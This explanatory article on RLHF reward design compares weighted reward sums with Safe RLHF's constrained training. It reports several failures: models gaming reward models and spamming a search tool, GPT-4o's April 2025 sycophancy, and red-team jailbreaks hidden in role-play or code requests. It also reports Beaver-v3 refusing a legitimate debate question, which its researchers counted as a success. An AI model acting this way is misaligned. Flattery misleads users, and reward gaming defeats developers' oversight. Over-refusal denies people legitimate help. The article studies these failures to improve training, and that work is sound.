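# Constrained and multi-objective RLHF as an alternative to weighted reward sums

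## How are several rewards combined, and how can adding one bring back a corrected behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce answers that people judge to be good. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text from a very large collection of writing. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, which may not answer a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, completed a phrase about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model that had also gone through RLHF and related training gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

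Developers who use RLHF now often train against more than one reward. They score answers for qualities such as helpfulness, safety, correctness and style, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. This is simple, but a reward added later can undo a behaviour that an earlier reward was maintaining. Researchers have proposed alternatives, including enforcing limits on harm during training, multiplying rewards instead of adding them, and training separately for separate goals.

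### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. First, a developer trains a model to follow instructions. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains another model, the reward model, on those comparisons. Third, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

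The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by their results against each other. The formula ties the chance that a person prefers one answer to the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

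Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of one point means that about 73% of judgements should go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps fit the recorded choices, by minimising the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost.

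This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. The size of a difference is also hard to interpret, because it reflects how consistently people agreed as well as how much better one answer was. Two reward models trained on different sets of comparisons therefore have no common unit, which is a problem when their scores are added together.

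A reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want. If training pushes hard enough, the language model finds answers that score well without being good, a failure known as overoptimisation. The usual protection is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

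$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the answers that the new model writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of change, and if training reached the exact optimum the result would be

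$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one answer outscores another by a gap $g$, training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by $e^{g/\beta}$. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every gap.

The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, but it is only weak protection for behaviours that earlier training has already corrected. The penalty depends on how far probabilities move and not on what the answers contain, so it penalises a step towards flattery as much as an equally large step towards correct arithmetic. Developers also loosen it in practice. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on the Chinese company's reasoning model, used a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps in the first round of reinforcement learning.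 Replacing the reference model this way limits the speed of drift more than its total extent.

### The weighted sum

With several rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the common approach is to fix a weight for each and train on the total:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Summing separate rewards is attractive partly because reinforcement learning algorithms expect a single number. The larger benefit is that teams can update their reward models independently. A safety team can retrain its model on new labels, or replace it, without changing the helpfulness model. If a developer instead trained one reward model on all the comparisons, they would have to retrain the whole model for every change of policy, and annotators would have to weigh accuracy against rudeness in a single judgement.

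DeepSeek-AI published such a sum in full. In the last stage of training, the reward for its R1 model was

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

with no coefficients, so every weight is one. The reasoning part comes from rules: a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right, or runs the model's code against test cases, and a further rule checks the format. The general part relies on two reward models that the company built separately. One, for helpfulness, learned from 66,000 pairs of answers which an earlier DeepSeek model had judged, four times per pair. The other, for safety, learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belongs either to the helpfulness set or to the safety set and receives only that score. The two goals thus never meet in the score of a single answer, though they do meet in the one set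 of parameters that both of them modify.

DeepSeek-AI added the language reward late, because the model had been mixing languages in its written reasoning. The reward equals the share of words in the target language. It slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted because the reasoning became easier to read.

The helpfulness reward model caused a worse trade-off. DeepSeek-AI found that with longer training, the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The company attributed this to the language model learning to exploit biases in the reward model. A reward for pleasant answers was reducing the coding ability that other rewards had built. To limit this, DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

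A weighted sum lets an answer make up in one term what it loses in another, at a rate fixed by the weights, and training reinforces any trade that raises the total. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on training runs on one or a few graphics processors, reports this problem in a search agent with a five-part reward. The model exploited the plain sum, and Verma switched to a reward that depends on the answer being correct. Developers still need several reward terms, however. In the same project, training on answer accuracy alone collapsed while training on several rewards did not, and without rewards for behaviour the agent began spamming its search tool.

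Weighted sums are also less modular than they seem. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a small system with five separate penalties, against echoing the prompt, repetition, lack of variety, suspicious patterns and empty answers. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3 points, but together they outweighed a positive reward that typically ran from 0.1 to 0.8. The model fell back on the safest output available, repeating the prompt, then the system prompt, then any familiar text. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60 to 75%. (*RLNVR* gives 0.85 points as the maximum total penalty for the failing version in one place and for the repaired version in another.) The paper advises sizing penalties against the rewards they will be combined with, never in isolation. That is sensible, but it removes much of the sum's appeal, because a team that adds a term must now reconsider everyone else's.

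### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an added reward going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, telling users what pleased them. Besides flattery, OpenAI listed validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

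OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training in terms close to a weighted sum. OpenAI rates each answer with reward signals from a variety of sources, covering whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI is always trying new signals. It tests many small changes to training independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that.

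OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that, in combination, the changes reduced the effect of its main, or "primary", reward signal, which until then had limited sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

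OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The account contains no weights, no description of the primary signal, and no experiment in which the company retrained the model without the thumbs data. OpenAI therefore did not establish the common retelling, that adding a thumbs-up reward made the model sycophantic, although it may be mostly true.

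The checks before release missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, probably because it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway, a decision it later said was wrong. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, so there was no score that could have blocked the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a harsher account from the New York Times, in which an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic and management overrode the warning because it put engagement figures first. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy.

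### What OpenAI did next

After rolling back the April version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wanted later models to be less sycophantic than the restored version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations representative of real use, scored each answer for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI does not describe how it combined the score with its other rewards. Given its earlier description of its training, it probably added the score to the sum as one more term.

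It worked, at least by OpenAI's measurements. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports similar findings from outside OpenAI. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026.

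These results show that a dedicated reward can reduce sycophancy. They don't show what would happen to sycophancy if another reward were added, because the sycophancy reward is now in the same position as the old "primary signal" was before April 2025. But OpenAI now had a way to measure sycophancy, and could notice a relapse if it kept measuring. The system card for a later update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no separate sycophancy test. It covers related behaviours such as emotional reliance, and one of its results shows that an improvement can partly reverse. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies within policy rose from 0.816 to 0.967 over several models, then fell to 0.901 in the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regarded the drop as statistically significant, though it saw no increase in bad answers in its online tests. It did not trace the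 drop to a reward, and outsiders can't do so because the new model differs from the old one in too many ways.

### A reward that spread

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

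The evidence is much better than in the sycophancy case. OpenAI checked how individual reward signals scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, which nobody had intended.

The reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit grew stronger because some of the model's rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and answers like these were then used as examples in later supervised training. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed a further increase. OpenAI had to add a written instruction to its coding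 tool to suppress the habit there.

The goblin habit was harmless and new, not an old habit coming back, but it still bears on corrected behaviours. All prompts train the same model, so what one reward teaches on 2.5% of them can turn up on the rest. This undermines the defence that a developer can safely add a reward to a weighted sum by applying it only to a narrow class of prompts, as DeepSeek-AI did when it kept helpfulness and safety prompts apart. Removing the reward afterwards does not remove what the model has learned from it, or what later training sets have copied.

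### Dilution and conflict

Here, a "corrected behaviour" means an unwanted behaviour that earlier training has reduced to an acceptable level. Adding a reward to the weighted sum can weaken the correction by diluting the existing rewards or conflicting with them.

Dilution occurs when a developer keeps the weights adding up to one, because adding a reward then means reducing the weights on the old ones. This shrinks the penalty for flattery even if the new reward concerns something unrelated, such as the layout of tables. Dilution can also occur when the weights stay the same. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used, compares each answer with others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread. If a new reward widens the spread, differences in the old rewards count for less after the division. Without a fixed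 total weight or this kind of scaling, adding an unrelated reward doesn't change the effect of the old one.

Rewards can conflict even when their weights have no fixed total. A conflict occurs when the new reward favours answers that the old one penalised, and it can be unintended. For example, a thumbs-up button records whether the user liked an answer. If people like agreement even slightly more than correction, a reward based on the button favours agreement across millions of conversations. The stacked penalties in *RLNVR* also created a conflict, because almost any original answer risked triggering one.

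OpenAI's explanation of April 2025 describes both dilution and conflict. A primary signal whose influence weakens under the combined weight of other changes sounds like dilution, while feedback that favours agreeable answers is conflict. OpenAI did not separate the two, and outsiders cannot. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A developer can cure dilution by restoring the old reward to its former strength, with no loss on the new reward if the two are unrelated. In a conflict, strengthening the old reward means giving up some of the new one, so someone has to decide how much flattery to accept for a given gain in user satisfaction. In a weighted sum, the weights determine that trade-off, and developers chose them before the new reward existed.

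Developers will keep adding rewards, and OpenAI's remedy for sycophancy was itself another reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives the usual argument for replacing the weighted sum, that a single reward may be inadequate when objectives compete. A more specific test for any replacement is whether a behaviour that training has corrected stays corrected when someone adds a reward that nobody had in mind at the time, without a person having to notice the damage and reset the weights by hand.

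## How does Safe RLHF make safety a constraint instead of a reward term?

A weighted sum gives harm a fixed weight, so a harmful answer can still score well if it is helpful enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) takes harm out of the sum and limits its average level instead. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the penalty that keeps average harm at that level.

### Constrained decision processes

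The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning, a field that deals with problems such as getting a robot to finish a job without hitting anything. Ordinary reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward $J(\pi)$. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with a threshold $b_i$:

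$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

where $J^{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$. Only policies that respect every threshold are candidates, and the best one is the candidate with the highest reward.

Suppose a developer must choose between three finished models. Model A has an average reward of 10 and an average cost of −1, model B has 12 and +2, and model C has 5 and −3. A cost threshold of zero rules out B, whatever its reward. A then beats C because it has the higher reward, and C gets no credit for being safer than the threshold requires. If the developer instead subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, the choice depends on that weight, with B winning at 0.5, A at 1 and C at 3.

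In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Dai and colleagues give the reward and the cost only at the last token, so both are scores for the whole answer.

### Separate labels for help and harm

To apply this to RLHF, Dai and colleagues needed a measure of harm with a meaningful threshold, so they changed how people label answers. Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and it counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include hate speech, privacy violations and financial crime. They then compare answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

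For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, annotators rank a detailed, well-organised plan as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, and they label only the refusal safe. If they could give only one overall preference, each annotator would have to decide how much harm is acceptable in a helpful answer, and different annotators would decide differently.

Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when they labeled helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). In the researchers' own spot checks, accuracy was at least 90% with separate labels and below 80% with a single one. But annotators had trouble understanding the separation at first, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain it. Of about 200 candidate annotators, 70 passed the entry test.

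Dai and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary RLHF on single overall preference labels. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Because both the labels and the training method differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the labels.

### The reward model and the cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. That loss alone would not be enough to set a limit on harm, because it doesn't give a score of zero a fixed meaning.

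The cost model gets around this by learning from the safe and unsafe labels as well as from the comparisons. Let $y_h$ be the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the cost model $C$ is

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(x,y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

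The comparison term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's, while the label terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the label terms, but the same answer with a cost of −2 adds about 2.13. The label terms are mathematically equivalent to comparing each answer with an imaginary one whose cost is zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The cost model is therefore still a Bradley–Terry model, but with a fixed zero point.

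The safety labels made a large difference. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained without them predicted 69.5% of the harmlessness comparisons correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing. With the labels, the model from the first round of training predicted 74.47% of the comparisons correctly and matched 95.62% of the safety labels.

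The comparisons were also needed, because harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. A classifier learns whether an answer is safe or harmful, whereas the comparisons also rank answers within each category, so training can reward the model for replacing a very harmful answer with a slightly harmful one.

In the second and third rounds, the sign of the cost model's output matched the safety label for only about 85% of test answers. The constraint relies on this model to measure cost, so it can be no more accurate than the model is.

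### From every answer to the average

Ideally, the constraint would apply to every answer:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt and answer}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $\theta$ is the language model's parameters. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to solve with a neural network because the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a bad answer that it might write once in a billion attempts would break the constraint.

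Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d$$

The developer chooses the number $d$ as a safety margin. With $d = 0$, the average cost can be as high as 0, the border between safe and unsafe. With $d = 3$, it must be −3 or lower. Dai and colleagues used $d = 0$ in their first round of training and $d = 3$ in the other two. A weakness of constraining the average is that many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

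### The training loop

Since reinforcement learning algorithms expect a single number, the Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training adjusts the language model's parameters to minimize the bracket, which means high reward and low cost, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ to maximize it. If the average cost is over the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and raising $\lambda$ increases the bracket without bound. If the cost is under the limit, $J_C$ is negative and the best choice for $\lambda$ is zero. The model can therefore avoid an ever-growing penalty only by keeping its average cost within the limit.

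Training alternates between updating the language model and adjusting $\lambda$. The language model writes a batch of answers, and the reward and cost models score them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change to the model small, then updates the language model with $\lambda$ held fixed. Finally, the program adjusts $\lambda$ according to a moving average of recent costs.

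The simplest rule for adjusting the multiplier appears in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library from the same Peking University group. In the notation used here, it is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\, J_C\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at 1, and that some style of answering gains 3 points of reward but adds 1.5 points of cost. The net value of this risky style is $3 - 1.5\lambda$, which is 1.5 at the start, so training encourages it. With invented figures for the average cost, five updates might go as follows:

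| Update | $J_C$ (above zero = over the limit) | $\lambda$ before | $\lambda$ after | Net value of the risky style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.90 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | +0.30 |

While the model's average cost is over the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises until the risky style no longer increases the training objective. Once the cost is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and by the fifth update the risky style increases the objective again. The cost will then rise again, and $\lambda$ with it. If these swings die down, $\lambda$ settles at the level that just holds the average cost at its limit. It then has the same effect as a fixed weight of that size, but the developer did not have to know the weight in advance.

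Dai and colleagues used a slightly different rule, which adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

The multiplier therefore never reaches zero, and it changes faster when it is large. If $\alpha = 0.04$, the value in the later rounds, and the model is 2 points over the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 4 to about 5.5 and a multiplier of 1 to 1.08, but hardly changes a multiplier of 0.1. After a long stretch of safe answers, the multiplier could be so small that a new violation would add almost no penalty for many updates. The experiment did not test this, because each round reset the multiplier to 0.5 or 1.

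Dai and colleagues also divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too big. The reward then has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which add up to one. At $\lambda = 1$ each gets half, and at $\lambda = 4$ helpfulness gets 20% and harm 80%. This is also a form of dilution, but here helpfulness loses weight to safety, and only while $\lambda$ stays high. The KL penalty keeps the same strength because the researchers include a share of it in both the reward and the cost. They also add a term that trains the model on ordinary instruction-following examples alongside the reinforcement learning.

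Safe RLHF replaces one hand-picked weight with a threshold, a starting value for the multiplier and a rate at which the multiplier updates. OmniSafe warns that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the last two. Values that are too large may leave the model with a low reward, and values that are too small may let it break the constraint.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. They then put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the training loop.

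From the second round, the researchers also attacked the latest model themselves (red-teaming) and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Some attacks asked for role-play, and others hid a harmful request inside a demand for a fixed format or a computer program. In one kind of failure, the model refused but still gave harmful content. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer and then compared knives with guns.

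The data mix changed as the model improved. In the first round, Dai and colleagues used 3,491 safety-related prompts that the model did not yet handle safely, but no red-team prompts. The third round used 942 such safety-related prompts and 636 red-team prompts. The number of comparisons in which both answers were unsafe fell from 13,687 to 1,973, out of more than 30,000 in each round.

On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. To compare overall quality, Dai and colleagues used Elo scores, a system from chess that turns the results of paired contests into ratings:

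| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B, in Elo points | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 |
| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings mean that Beaver-v3 would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and about 80% on harmlessness.

The third round is the most relevant to whether corrected behaviours return. By then the model was already fairly safe, and training mainly raised helpfulness while harmlessness held steady. But Safe RLHF also retrained the cost model and added new attacks before that round, so the constraint was not the only thing that kept harmful answers from returning.

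Some of the improvement may have come from refusing legitimate requests. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some and Beaver-v3 refused. The researchers present the refusal as a success, although a student preparing for a debate might ask the same question. They did not measure over-refusal separately, and the Elo score for overall helpfulness can rise even if over-refusal increases.

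### Against seven fixed weights

The most direct evidence for the adjustable multiplier is a comparison with the weighted sum. Dai and colleagues trained models on

$$R_\nu(x,y) = R(x,y) - \nu\, C(x,y)$$

with $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

The weights of 5 and above favoured harmlessness too strongly, and those of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness too strongly. The weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to Safe RLHF's multiplier, which is large while the model is unsafe and shrinks once the model meets the constraint. A fixed weight penalises harm just as strongly even when the answers are already safe enough.

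This is reasonable evidence that a changing weight is better than a badly chosen fixed one, and that a good fixed one is hard to find. It is weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have done as well, because the grid was coarse, with nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, and GPT-4 was the only judge. The researchers did use the same procedure for every method to avoid overoptimisation. They picked the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each training run, using a small human evaluation and scores from their own reward and cost models.

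### Limits of the experiment

Alpaca-7B was a small model even in 2023, and the experiment covered only single questions and answers. The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% also can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round brought new labels and new reward and cost models, and the later rounds added red-team prompts aimed at the previous model's weaknesses. Dai and colleagues credit the red-teaming with part of the gain in harmlessness. They did not run three rounds of ordinary RLHF with the same new data, so the constraint's contribution over all three rounds is unknown. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so it partly measured resistance to kinds of attack used in training.

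More importantly, Safe RLHF did not test whether the constraint would hold if another reward, such as one for user approval, were added after training a safe model. The experiment used one reward for helpfulness and one constraint on harm throughout. The researchers said they intended to include more kinds of preference in future work.

The method was also expensive for an academic project. Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on equipment. Each round took about two weeks of labelling and a week of quality control, compared with 10 to 20 hours of training. Constraining another behaviour, such as flattery, requires new labels that define the limit of acceptable flattery.

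### Safe RLHF-V and other successors

The group released its code, data and models, which probably contributed to the method's influence. The project page, PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, describes a dataset of up to a million labelled pairs. The code repository had about 1,600 GitHub stars by July 2026, and PaddleNLP's *RLHF*, a guide to another language-model toolkit, draws on the group's code, data and models.

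Later researchers have often reused the Beaver reward and cost models instead of training their own. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used them for both training and evaluation. This saves time, but the evaluation cannot detect errors in the reward and cost models that the language model learned to exploit in training. The researchers added GPT-4 as a second judge because of possible bias. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same objective and a later pair of Beaver models to fine-tune Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters.

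*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes several of the original researchers, is the most direct extension of Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. The team found that simple safe and unsafe labels did not work well for images, because annotators looked at different parts of the same picture and reached different verdicts. They therefore graded unsafe content as minor, moderate or severe. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 kinds of harm.

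The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, while the cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 comparisons.

Training was also less stable than with text alone. Ordinary updates to the multiplier $\lambda$ could make the model collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped it with what they call a budget bound. In the run they describe, the starting model was over the cost threshold, and $\lambda$ quickly rose to its cap and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer. It then swung up and down as the cost hovered near the threshold, and finally fell to zero, by which point the model was meeting the constraint without a penalty.

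However, the cap weakens the constraint. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, the penalty has a fixed weight, as in a weighted reward sum, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Ji and colleagues report that the method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, with GPT-4o as the judge. These figures seem to be relative gains over an even win rate of 0.5 against the original model. They don't measure a reduction in the share of harmful answers. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of the three models in the study, the average win rate for helpfulness across five test sets was 0.671, which is 34.3% above 0.5. The average for safety was 0.667, which is 33.4% above 0.5 and close to the reported 34.2%.

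Training for safety alone sometimes produced a much safer model than Safe RLHF-V did. On the BeaverTails-V test set, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Ji and colleagues trained with PPO only for safety had a safety win rate of 0.957. The Safe RLHF-V version had win rates of 0.579 for safety and 0.770 for helpfulness. This gap is partly intended, because constrained training aims to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping it safe enough. Whether 0.579 is safe enough depends on the threshold and on the accuracy of the cost model.

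Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with fixed weights on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When training adjusted the multiplier, win rates for both helpfulness and safety stayed at around 70% whatever its starting value. This supports the earlier result on a different model and suggests that the cap made the method less sensitive to at least one of the settings in OmniSafe's warning.

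Other successors change the training loop. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. SafeDPO, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists among the follow-ups, handles the constraint through supervised learning, without reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA applies a constrained decision process to robot-control models, with a separate budget for each safety cost.

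*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version for language models with many objectives. Training adjusts a separate multiplier for each constrained objective, while the remaining rewards stay in a weighted sum. A developer who adds a reward must therefore decide whether to include it in the sum or give it its own threshold.

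## What does a constraint do that a fixed weight does not when a reward is added?

Safe RLHF can look like a weighted sum, since every update trains the language model on $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus a weighted cost. If $\lambda$ ends up at 1.5, it might seem that the developer could have fixed the weight at 1.5 from the start.

### When the two methods give the same model

In theory this objection is correct, provided that training includes a KL penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives the best policy for any fixed multiplier:

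$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

This is the standard RLHF optimum with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. The formula depends on the value of $\lambda$ but not on how training arrived at it, so a weight fixed at the final multiplier has the same optimum. The same holds with several constraints, each of which adds its own term to the exponent.

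The KL penalty matters because it leaves only one best policy for each multiplier. Suppose there is no KL penalty and a model can give only two answers. The bold answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cautious answer has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If the average cost must not exceed zero, the best policy gives each answer half the time. At the matching multiplier of 0.5, both answers are worth 0.5, so every mixture of the two is also worth 0.5, including a policy that always gives the bold answer and breaks the constraint.

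*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes, citing the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), that training with weights frozen at the optimal multipliers may not reach the constrained solution. More generally, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward can express a broad class of goals that includes constrained decision processes.

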